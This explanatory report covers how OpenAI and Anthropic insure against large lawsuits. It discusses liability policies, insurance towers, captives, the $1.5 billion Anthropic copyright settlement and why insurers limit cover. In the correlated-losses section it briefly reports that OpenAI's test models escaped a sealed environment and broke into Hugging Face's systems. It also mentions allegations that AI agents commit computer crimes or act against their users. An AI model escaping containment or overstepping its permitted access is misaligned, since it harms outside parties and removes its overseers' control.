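# How OpenAI and Anthropic insure against large lawsuits, and the reports of self-insurance

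## How large companies insure against lawsuits

Liability insurance pays what a company owes to others, and often its legal costs, up to a maximum called the limit. Almost every large business carries some. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, meaning they build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and both have faced lawsuits with billions of dollars at stake. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for such claims and had discussed forming its own insurance company, according to the Reuters account in Insurance Journal (2025).

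### What the policies pay for

Technology companies mostly rely on four kinds of liability policy: general liability, errors and omissions, cyber, and directors and officers. All four appear in OpenAI's job advertisement for a Head of Insurance and Risk Management.

According to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Commercial general liability insurance*, general liability insurance pays for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as slander. It would pay, for example, if a visitor fell in the lobby or a product started a fire. It provides little coverage for copyright claims. *What Every Lawyer Should Know About Insurance Coverage for Intellectual Property Risk* (Skidmore, 2026) explains that many standard forms cover infringement in the company's own advertisements but exclude most other infringement. A claim that a developer copied books to train a model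 would be hard to fit within that coverage.

Errors and omissions insurance (E&O) covers customers' losses when a service goes wrong or a technology product does not work as intended. It typically excludes bodily injury and property damage, according to Buchalter's *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026), so a company whose software might hurt someone needs its general liability policy to cover that. Insurers often write E&O policies individually, and some policies cover copyright claims. Skidmore cites a May 2026 ruling by a bankruptcy court in Wisconsin that the insurer Hiscox had to defend the company CivilGEO against such claims under a professional liability policy.

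Cyber insurance covers the costs of data breaches, ransomware and other security failures, both the company's own losses and claims by outsiders. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* points out that it usually does not cover a chatbot's false and damaging statement about someone, because no security breach has occurred. Some cyber policies include media cover that extends to copyright, though most exclude at least some intellectual property claims.

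Directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers lawsuits, typically by shareholders, over how a company's leaders have run it. Abrams (2025), who heads claims at the insurer Baleen Specialty, notes that it also often excludes intellectual property disputes. She writes that copyright disputes could still lead to claims on these policies indirectly, because shareholders might sue directors for failing to oversee how their company uses AI.

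Coverage also depends on timing. An "occurrence" policy covers injury that happens while the policy is in force, no matter when the claim is made. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims made during the policy period. Insurers sell an extension for earlier events, but it excludes claims the company already knew about when the policy began. A developer that is already a defendant therefore can't buy ordinary cover for that lawsuit. Specialist insurers do sell separate contingent policies on the outcome of existing litigation, and they negotiate what each one covers.

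### Layers, brokers and reinsurance

Most large policies start with a retention, the part of a loss that the company pays itself before its insurers pay anything. A primary policy covers losses above the retention, and a series of "excess" policies covers losses above that, each starting where the one below stops. Together, these policies are called a tower. Lewis and Vieyra's *Practical steps for managing complex insurance towers* gives an example in which the primary insurer covers the first $50 million, a second insurer the next $25 million, and a third the next $50 million.

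Companies build towers because one insurer often can't or won't sell as much cover as they need. Capacity, the total cover that insurers are willing and able to sell for a given risk, is spread among firms in the United States, London and Bermuda. A broker such as Aon explains the client's business to these insurers, negotiates terms and fits the layers together, but carries none of the risk. When a broker reports that capacity is short, it is describing how much cover other firms will sell.

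The drug manufacturer Pharmacia bought a $200 million tower of D&O cover through a broker from thirteen insurers, beginning with a $25 million primary policy, and later sought payment for a shareholder class action. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit (2024) held that one of the excess insurers, Twin City, owed nothing because Pharmacia could not show that it had met a condition in Twin City's policy. The condition required insurers lower in the tower to admit liability, and it saved Twin City a potential $10 million, according to Morris, Manning & Martin's *Excess Insurer's Policy Conditions Shield It* (2024). The total size of a tower is therefore the most a company can collect. The amount it receives depends on the terms of each policy, and an exclusion may appear in one policy but not in another.

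Chubb, Zurich and National Indemnity, part of Berkshire Hathaway, jointly offer up to $100 million of excess liability cover in a single policy, which is large by industry standards. Menapace (2025), in *New Excess Program to Benefit Policyholders With 100M of Coverage Available*, presents this as a way to avoid the friction of towers, which stack layers of cover from different insurers. In a tower, insurers near the bottom may overpay to settle one claim and leave early. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers in one copyright case is fifteen times the policy's maximum cover.

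Insurance companies buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, which lets them sell clients more cover. For example, an insurer that wants to keep only $10 million of a risk can sell a $25 million policy if a reinsurer takes the other $15 million. If reinsurers share the insurer's doubts and decline the risk, the insurer must keep the whole $25 million or sell a smaller policy.

### Cash, reserves and captives

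Self-insurance means that a company pays losses from its own money, whether or not it has set aside a reserve for them. Journalists tend to use the term loosely, so it can refer to different arrangements.

The simplest way to self-insure is to pay claims out of cash as they fall due. A company may instead put money into a reserve account in advance. This makes it more likely that the cash will be available, but the money still belongs to the company, so the company still bears the loss when it pays a claim. American tax law reflects this by letting a business deduct insurance premiums from its taxable income when it pays them, but money in a self-insurance reserve only after it has paid a loss.

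A captive is a licensed insurance company owned by the business it insures. About 90% of Fortune 500 companies have one, according to *Captive Insurance Companies*, a guide from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. The guide describes captives as "essentially a form of self-insurance". Oil companies pioneered them about 50 years ago for losses that were hard to insure, and Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, reports that owners of AI data centres are now starting to use them too.

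The Ninth Circuit's 1987 tax case *Clougherty Packing Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* illustrates the mechanics. Clougherty was a California meat processor with over 1,000 workers, and the state required it to insure against their injury claims or get permission to self-insure.

Clougherty first needed a domicile, the jurisdiction that licenses and supervises the captive. It chose Colorado and set up a subsidiary there, Lombardy Insurance Corporation. More than 70 jurisdictions now have captive laws. Bermuda has the most captives, and Vermont has the most in the United States. Regulators want to know whether the new insurer could pay its claims. The Florida Office of Insurance Regulation considers factors including the captive's assets relative to its risks, the expertise of its managers and the soundness of its plan, according to its *Captive Insurance*.

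Clougherty then put $1 million of capital into Lombardy, and Colorado issued the licence. Unlike an ordinary reserve, a captive has to meet capital and reserve rules, and its parent can't simply take the money back for another use.

Clougherty bought its policy from Fremont, an unrelated insurer authorised to operate in California. Fremont passed 92% of the premium to Lombardy, Clougherty's own subsidiary, and charged a fee of 5% of the premium for running the programme. In the first tax year, Clougherty paid $840,000, of which Lombardy received $772,900.

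When a worker made a claim, Fremont paid it and then collected up to $100,000 of it from Lombardy. Fremont bore anything above that, and would have borne the whole claim if Lombardy had gone bankrupt.

Lombardy was in effect Fremont's reinsurer. A captive can also buy reinsurance, because it is an insurer itself, and this gives it access to sellers who deal with insurance companies. Most captives do this. Those of energy and drug companies typically reinsure catastrophe losses beyond the first $100 million or $200 million, according to Insurance Times.

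### Who bears the loss

Clougherty wanted to deduct the premiums that ended up in Lombardy, its insurance subsidiary, but the tax authorities refused. To decide whether Clougherty had transferred any risk, the court looked only at Clougherty's own assets. If Lombardy paid a worker's $50,000 claim, Lombardy would be worth $50,000 less. Because Clougherty owned all of Lombardy, it would lose $50,000 too, just as if it had paid the worker directly. The court concluded that this was self-insurance.

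Seven Tax Court judges had dissented before the case was appealed, and one appeals judge concurred only because precedent bound him, complaining that the arrangement "looks like insurance, feels like insurance, and smells like insurance". The dispute was over how far tax law must treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate companies. Whatever the legal answer, money that a parent pays to its captive stays within the same corporate group.

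A captive moves risk out of the group only to the extent that it buys reinsurance or takes in outside capital. The court mentioned an extreme case, a ruling in which the tax authorities were willing to recognise insurance where a captive had 31 unrelated shareholders, none of them in control, and no policy made up more than five percent of its risks. A loss suffered by one owner of that captive is paid mostly with other people's money.

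Suppose a company loses a lawsuit and owes $1 billion. It has a $10 million retention. Its captive, which has bought no reinsurance, covers the next $100 million, and outside insurers cover the $200 million above that.

| Who pays (invented example) | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, under the retention | $10 million | The group's |
| Captive | $100 million | The group's |
| Outside insurers | $200 million | Outsiders' |
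| Parent, above all cover | $690 million | The group's |

The parent pays $700 million, including the retention, and the captive pays $100 million, so the group bears $800 million, the same as it would have without a captive. If the captive had reinsured $80 million of its layer, the group would have borne $720 million, plus the price of the reinsurance. To reduce its share much further, the company would need outsiders to cover hundreds of millions of dollars more, and forming a captive does not by itself secure that coverage.

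When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, BP's Guernsey captive insurer, Jupiter, had a limit of $700 million and no reinsurance. BP announced a $20 billion fund for claims. It had some cover through Lloyd's of London, but Milliman's *Deepwater Horizon* (2010) still called the company "essentially self-insured". Alan Fleming, a former head of the British risk managers' association Airmic, told Insurance Times that BP had moved away from the insurance market partly because the market lacked the capacity for this type of environmental loss. Jupiter's retention per event rose from $500 million in 2008 to $1.5 billion by April 2011, according to Insurance Journal (2011). A company with BP's resources could bear that risk, but the same structure would be much more dangerous for a company with less cash. Policyholders of a failed captive may also be left unprotected.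 One state law in NAIC's *Captive Insurance Company Laws* denies captives and their parents any benefit from the guaranty funds that protect customers of insolvent insurers.

### Deliberate wrongdoing

Companies cannot insure against every loss. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, insurers do not have to pay for losses that a policyholder causes by a "wilful act", though they still have to cover negligence, under the statute in FindLaw's *California Code, Insurance Code*. Courts read this rule into every insurance policy, even if the policy doesn't mention it, as the California Supreme Court noted in *Century-National Ins. v. Garcia*. Many policies also exclude intentional acts, and some jurisdictions forbid insurance for regulatory fines, although the cost of defending against them is more often insurable.

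This matters a good deal in copyright cases, where a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of actual loss, and more if the infringement was wilful. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) estimates that Anthropic faced possible damages in the tens of billions of dollars because so many books were at issue. Evidence that a company knew it was copying pirated books would push damages up, and an insurer would use the same evidence to refuse payment. A verdict of wilful infringement might not settle whether the insurer must pay, because "wilful" need not mean the same thing in copyright law as in insurance law. A settlement such as Anthropic's, which a federal judge approved in July 2026 according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), also leaves that question open, because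 it ends the case without a trial on the point.

Insurers can reach a similar result through the wording of general liability policies, which typically cover only injuries from an "accident". A Delaware court, applying California law, relied on that word when it ruled that Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction. The court reasoned that Meta had chosen its design features deliberately, so the alleged harm was no accident. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* (2026) criticises the ruling, which was still open to appeal in March 2026. Most courts accept that a deliberate act can have accidental results, and the firm sees no clear reason to treat intentional software design differently from the intentional design of any other product.

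## October 2025: what was reported about OpenAI and Anthropic

On 8 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits that could cost billions of dollars. Both companies had ordinary business insurance, but the newspaper's sources thought it was far too small for the claims the companies might face over AI.

### Who said what

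Much of the detail came from people the newspaper did not name.

| Claim in the Financial Times | Whose word |
|---|---|
| OpenAI has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks | People familiar with the policy |
| The true figure is much lower | Another person familiar with the policy |
| OpenAI has considered self-insurance, using investors' money | Two people |
| OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive | One of those two |
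| Anthropic is partly using its own funds for potential settlements | One person with knowledge of the matter |
| Insurers lack the capacity to cover AI model providers | Kevin Kalinich of Aon, by name |
| OpenAI has insurance, is evaluating different structures and has no captive | OpenAI |

Anthropic declined to comment. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its reporter Dey, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

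The $300 million is the only figure in the table that another source contradicted. People on both sides of that disagreement told the Financial Times that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's potential losses. One person may have added up a whole tower of policies while another counted only the part written for AI risks, but this is a guess because nobody has published the policies.

"Emerging AI risks" is also vague. Dey does not specify whether the cover applies to copyright claims, injuries or both, or when it began. The start date matters because the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and a policy bought after that would ordinarily not cover that lawsuit, whatever the policy's limit.

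OpenAI's reply is compatible with the anonymous claims about self-insurance, because a company can discuss a captive insurer without forming one. Two people said OpenAI had considered setting money aside, but neither is reported to have said it had done so.

The claim about Anthropic comes from one person. According to Dey, Anthropic was partly using its own funds for "potential settlements", which is less specific than saying it was paying a particular settlement that way. "Partly" suggests that other money was also available, perhaps insurance, but Dey doesn't identify it. As Econofact notes, it is unclear how much of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement Anthropic would pay directly.

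Other outlets missed some of these distinctions. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) called Aon an insurer and wrote that OpenAI had secured its cover from Aon. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported the $300 million figure without mentioning that anyone disputed it. Asianet Newsable's headline said the companies "plan" to use investors' money, but the article said they were only considering it.

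### Aon and Kevin Kalinich

Aon is OpenAI's broker, not its insurer. If OpenAI does have $300 million of cover, that is the amount other firms agreed to risk.

Kalinich, whom the Financial Times described as Aon's head of cyber risk, said the insurance sector as a whole lacked enough capacity for model providers. He did not confirm a figure for OpenAI. His remark is still useful because brokers such as Aon deal directly with insurers.

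He had made a similar point publicly ten weeks earlier, when he told a Senate subcommittee on 30 July 2025 that a few insurers had created AI-specific cover, but with limits too small for larger clients (Kalinich, 2025, *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*). He said other insurers were adding exclusions to their ordinary policies. Some errors and omissions policies excluded claims over decisions made "solely or materially" by algorithms. Cyber policies might exclude the unauthorised use of training data unless the policyholder could show explicit consent, which a developer accused of training on copyrighted books would struggle to do.

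Kalinich blamed the gaps partly on a lack of past losses to base prices on, and he warned that AI could cause many claims at once. He was still fairly optimistic that insurers could keep up with AI if they improved their risk models and the law allocated liability clearly.

This testimony is better evidence of a general shortage than the anonymous figures, because Kalinich gave it under his own name and before the Financial Times report existed. It is much less specific, though, since "larger clients" could mean any big business that uses AI, and he did not describe any developer's policy. Aon also has a commercial interest in the subject because it makes money by arranging cover, and Kalinich used the hearing to ask for predictable liability rules. He cited as a model the SAFETY Act of 2002, which protects companies that sell anti-terrorism technology from some lawsuits.

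### Why Anthropic's exposure was so large

Anthropic had the largest known bill. Andrea Bartz and two other authors had brought a class action against the company for downloading books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. They represented everyone who owned the rights to the books at issue. Anthropic agreed to settle in the late summer of 2025, a few months before the trial was due to start.

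The notice sent to class members listed statutory damages, which require no proof of loss, as $200 to $150,000 per work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The class included only books that had a standard identification number and whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time to claim such damages, a total of 482,460 works.

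| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200, the minimum if the infringer had no reason to know | $96 million |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The potential damages were large mainly because so many works were involved. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per book, damages for nearly half a million books would exceed $300 million, the disputed figure for OpenAI's insurance coverage.

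Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic could have faced damages of up to $1 trillion. At $150,000 per work, that would take about 6.7 million works, nearly 14 times as many as the settlement covers. Most of the millions of books in the pirate libraries were not on the final list. The $72.4 billion in the table is a more realistic ceiling for this class, and even an award of that size might not have survived an appeal. Courts have worried that huge statutory awards to a large class may violate due process, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted when it rejected complaints that the settlement was too small. The authors could also have lost at trial and received nothing.

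Anthropic had good reason to settle anyway. The law professor Ed Lee told Fortune that a loss at trial had "at least the potential for business-ending liability".

The settlement left Anthropic with some copyright risk. It covers only what Anthropic did with the listed books before 25 August 2025, and authors can still sue over what Anthropic's models produce. Rights holders for 1,802 works opted out in time. At $150,000 each, those works alone could cost Anthropic about $270 million. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since filed their own lawsuits, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

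### Paying the $1.5 billion

Anthropic did not have to find the whole sum at once. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), which the authors' lawyers filed in September 2026, sets out four payments:

- $300 million within five business days of preliminary approval, which came in September 2025
- $300 million within five days of final approval, which came on 20 July 2026
- $450 million plus interest, which Anthropic paid on 19 August 2026
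- $450 million plus interest, due by 25 September 2027, or within 30 days of a "qualifying funding event" if that happens sooner

The first $300 million instalment was therefore due shortly before the Financial Times report. Unless insurers were going to pay all of it, Anthropic already needed to use company money for the settlement by then.

By September 2026 Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion, or 70% of the total before interest. Its IPO then brought the last payment forward. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reported on 20 November that the money was due within 30 days. Entangled Text sells AI writing tools and is not an established news organisation, but an IPO of that size fits the settlement's wording.

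The authors and publishers receive their money in stages too. Class Counsel calculated a first instalment of $2,203.56 for each of 449,731 claimed works, after legal fees and costs. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, this instalment was expected to go out in the week of 23 November 2026, with the rest to follow after Anthropic's last payment. Two groups of law firms have appealed, but they are contesting only their exclusion from the legal fees, so their appeals do not threaten the settlement.

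### The lawsuits against OpenAI

OpenAI has no comparable settlement. In October 2025, the New York Times and several groups of authors were suing it for copyright infringement, and a federal court in New York has still not decided whether OpenAI infringed their copyrights.

The news publishers in that litigation now assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports their argument that statutory damages should apply to each article separately. If the court agreed, and found that OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft had infringed every one of those works, the ordinary minimum of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion. However, the law treats the parts of a compilation as one work, so the total would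 be much smaller if the court counted each newspaper edition as a single work.

OpenAI could also owe nothing. It argues that training on the articles was fair use, a legal exception that permits some copying without the owner's permission. The US government has backed that defence, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was likely to be fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers was probably not, Rijo reports. OpenAI could therefore win on training and still owe damages for what ChatGPT shows its users.

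When the Financial Times published its report, OpenAI was also facing a wrongful-death suit from the family of a teenager who had died by suicide after using ChatGPT. Many more claims of harm have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) details the 13 complaints that states and private plaintiffs filed against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety and collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

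The other five were private lawsuits. The advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law helped to file four of them. It had already filed a dozen others, and California has consolidated many of the organisation's cases into one proceeding. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

Some of the states' allegations concern AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, as well as what chatbots tell people. Iowa has added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

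Readers could learn little about OpenAI's protection against these claims from a single total for its insurance, because injuries, copyright disputes and state penalties do not fall under the same policies. Insurance may not pay the penalties at all.

### Comparing the sums

The top figure for OpenAI's cover, $300 million, is one fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. This gives a sense of scale, but it compares one developer's cover with another's loss. It does not show how much insurance Anthropic had, and OpenAI's policies might not have covered a claim about pirated books. In OpenAI's own litigation, the news publishers could win $8.1 billion at the ordinary minimum, which is 27 times the $300 million, but this comparison is more speculative because they would have to win on every work.

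Investors' money was a much larger resource for both companies. OpenAI had raised about $60 billion by October 2025 and Anthropic about $32 billion, according to Semafor. The settlement equaled about 5% of what Anthropic had raised. The lawyer Tod Cohen pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* that it was less than 1% of the company's valuation. But a valuation is an estimate of what a company's shares are worth, and Anthropic could use that value to pay authors only by selling shares.

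Anthropic has since become far better able to pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. The settlement is about 1% of the amount raised. The maximum award of $72.4 billion would have been more than twice what Anthropic had raised by October 2025, but only a little over half of its cash a year later.

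## Why insurers offer frontier developers so little cover

Insurers offer frontier developers little cover partly because there are very few such developers, and partly because so many other policyholders depend on their models. The size of the potential lawsuits does not explain it by itself, because an insurer owes no more than the policy limit. An insurer that feared a $10 billion verdict could still sell $300 million of cover and know roughly the most it could lose.

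### A small pool and a shared fault

Suppose five developers each pay $15 million a year for $300 million of cover (all figures here are invented). Insurers collect $75 million a year, so they need four years of premiums to fund one full loss, even with no expenses. The price is fair if each developer has a 5% chance of a full loss every year. At those odds, there is a 26% chance of two or more full losses within four years, which would leave the insurers at least $300 million short.

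Now suppose 500 smaller firms with the same 5% risk each pay $150,000 for $3 million of cover. The total premium and total cover are the same as before, but in more than 19 years out of 20 the claims would come to between $45 million and $105 million, a range insurers can plan for.

Splitting each developer's policy among a dozen insurers reduces each insurer's loss, but also its premiums. A big insurer could offset a bad year of losses on AI developers with profits from car or house insurance, so having few AI policyholders needn't stop it from selling them cover. The harder problem is that nobody knows whether 5% is the right figure. If the true chance were 10%, expected losses would be twice the premiums, and with five policyholders, insurers might take years to notice.

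The other difficulty is correlated losses, where one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. An insurer might, for example, sell 1,000 policies of $10 million each to businesses that use the same AI model. Each business might have a 1% chance per year of a loss that uses up its policy.

| Invented example | Losses are independent | One fault hits everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
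| Usual year | About 10 claims | No claims |
| Bad year | Less than a 1 in 500 chance of losing over $200 million | A 1 in 100 chance of losing $10 billion |

The average is the same in both columns, but in the right-hand column the insurer needs access to $10 billion, which would take a century to build up from premiums of $100 million a year. Real cases would fall somewhere between the columns, since a fault might affect only customers who use the model for a particular task.

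Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who had said that insurers lacked capacity for model providers, made the same distinction in November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that he told the Financial Times the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's misfiring agent, but not a thousand losses at once. Acting on the same worry, Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but excluded events that could cause "widespread" harm.

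This explains the limits on AI users' policies better than the limits on the developers' own. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. If a faulty model cost a customer $10 million and the customer had paid $200,000 in fees over that period, the customer and its insurer would bear at least $9.8 million of the loss. Copyright claims are an exception, because the main developers promise to protect business customers against them.

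Correlation still matters to an insurer deciding whether to cover a developer. If the insurer already covers hundreds of businesses that rely on the developer's model, a policy for the developer adds another $25 million or $50 million to what it could lose from a single failure of that model.

The caps do not bind people outside those contracts. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI at the time. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, and CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed. An insurer covering a developer has to consider claims from third parties like Hugging Face as well as from customers.

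### The insurability test

Insurers have a checklist of nine criteria for deciding whether they can cover a new kind of risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published it in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied the criteria to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance company chief executives.

| Criterion | What insurers want | Concern about generative AI |
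|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Hard to judge without systematic testing |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case they can afford | One fault could disrupt many services |
| Average loss | Moderate typical claims | Large fines and damages |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate the odds | Little past data |
| Information asymmetry | To know nearly as much as the buyer | Buyers' systems and controls are hard to check |
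| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that buyers can afford | Uncertainty pushes prices up |
| Acceptable limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones |
| Public policy | Cover that fits society's values | Harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | Cover that the law allows | Copyright and liability law are unsettled |

The worst rating on their three-step scale was "violation of insurability under traditional insurance models". CSIS gives two conflicting accounts of the results. In its main discussion, maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry fail, five other criteria are under strain and one is sound. In its list of key judgements, loss frequency fails instead of average loss, and the remaining six criteria are all at risk. The Geneva Association's research summary supports the first account, because Jia and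 colleagues single out the same three criteria there. They also expect that, in the medium term, AI losses will become frequent enough for insurers to study.

The assessment describes its ratings as subjective and covers generative AI in business generally, so it can't settle how insurable OpenAI is. Its finding on one criterion, that insurers hesitate to offer high limits, describes the shortage more than it explains it.

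On average loss, CSIS argues that a single type of failure, AI confidently producing false content, has cost anywhere from 812 Canadian dollars to $1.5 billion. Its examples don't support this. The smallest loss did come from a false statement by Air Canada's chatbot. But Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was for downloading pirated books, and the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million to criminals who impersonated its executives with a deepfake. The $110 million that CSIS lists for Google is a plaintiff's demand, which Google may never pay. The examples do show that "AI risk" lumps together claims that an insurer would want to price separately.

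Information asymmetry leads to moral hazard, where a company takes less care once it has insurance, and adverse selection, where the companies most likely to have losses are the keenest to buy. The Geneva Association found some sign of adverse selection when it surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance. The most willing buyers were heavy users of generative AI and firms that had already had serious AI incidents (Carrier Management, 2025).

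A frontier developer ought to have an advantage here, because it controls its model and could let an insurer inspect it. In 2024, for example, AXA XL added generative AI cover to its cyber policies for companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not for those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. But inspection only helps if the insurer can interpret what it sees. Mosaic, which sells specialist cover for software that uses AI, refuses to insure large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT and calls their outputs "a black box", according to Tom's Hardware. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restrict access to the most capable ones and partly because the models have become too capable for public tests to measure.

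### Missing data and very large verdicts

Econofact notes that insurers lack reliable data on past AI incidents to base prices on. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025 and warned that most answers rested on opinion, because insurers collected little information about how clients used AI.

Insurance Journal (2026) cites a Gallagher study in which AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%. Insurers can learn little about cost from the number of lawsuits, however, because most of the big cases against developers have yet to produce a judgment. Developers also replace their models every few months. In the Geneva Association's report, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes that general-purpose models can answer so many kinds of question that insurers struggle to anticipate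 what might go wrong.

The Financial Times article of October 2025, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, adds that enormous damages awards against big US companies, known as "nuclear verdicts", have become more common. A policy limit caps what an insurer pays towards such a verdict, but more of these verdicts make it likelier that the insurer will pay the whole limit. An excess insurer whose $50 million layer starts at $250 million pays nothing towards a $200 million verdict and the full $50 million towards a $1 billion one. More nuclear verdicts would therefore most affect insurers at the top of a developer's insurance tower, where the developer would need to add cover.

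### Exclusions for businesses that use AI

Much of the evidence that insurers are cutting back cover for AI concerns policies held by ordinary businesses. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators to approve exclusions for AI. Berkley's proposal would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

Standard exclusions from the Insurance Services Office (ISO) followed in January 2026. ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes policy forms for much of the US market. The broadest of its new general liability exclusions removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and another applies to products and completed work.

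State regulators approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers requested, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most, according to an April 2026 report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. Rosanes writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025.

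These numbers reflect which forms insurers are allowed to use more than how often they use them. One insurer can generate dozens of records by filing in many states, and 2,369 of the 4,078 were in force. Insurers may attach a form in force to a policy, but they do not necessarily attach it to every one. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions but wanted the option to. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO wording at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting it.

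Competition may be discouraging some insurers from excluding AI. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* reported in June 2026 that falling prices in the liability market were making insurers reluctant to exclude it, because clients could go elsewhere. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

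CSIS also cites a chart of 14 AI risks against eight types of policy, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are marked as excluded. CSIS uses the chart to illustrate insurers' retreat, but the Geneva Association adapted it from a 2023 Aon document, which predates the new exclusions. Many of the gaps also exist because different policies are meant to cover different risks; D&O insurance, for example, isn't meant to pay for fire damage.

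The effect of these exclusions on OpenAI and Anthropic is uncertain. An exclusion for generative AI would be far more damaging to them than to a builder who used a chatbot for one estimate, because nearly everything they sell is generative AI. Under the broadest ISO form, a developer's general liability policy would still pay for a visitor's fall in the lobby but probably not for an injury blamed on its chatbot. But Trades Coverage counted filings by "admitted" insurers, whose policy wording goes through state regulators. A broker arranging layers of cover for a frontier developer would probably also approach insurers in London and Bermuda, whose wording need not appear in those filings.

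Lam defends exclusions, arguing that without them underwriters might refuse to insure a company at all. On that view, an AI exclusion keeps the rest of the policy available, which helps a builder but does little for an AI developer.

### Specialist AI policies

While some insurers were adding exclusions to ordinary policies, others began to sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018, with a policy that pays when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level. Newer sellers include Armilla, which offers up to $25 million per client, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers up to $50 million. PYMNTS reports that cover in this market ranges from $2 million to $50 million, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

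The top of that range is a sixth of the disputed $300 million figure for OpenAI. But most of these policies are for businesses that use AI, so their limits don't show what an insurer would offer a frontier developer in a negotiated deal. AIUC does insure at least one company that builds models, ElevenLabs, but ElevenLabs specializes in synthetic voices.

Stacking several specialist policies into a tower would give a developer more cover only if different insurers backed them. Armilla, for instance, sells policies on behalf of Chaucer and Axis, which carry the risk, so a second policy backed by the same firms might not add any capacity.

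The direct evidence about frontier developers is thus much more limited than the evidence about their customers. It consists mainly of Kalinich's statements, anonymous accounts of OpenAI's cover, Mosaic's refusal to insure large language models, and a warning in Anthropic's prospectus, reported by Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover.

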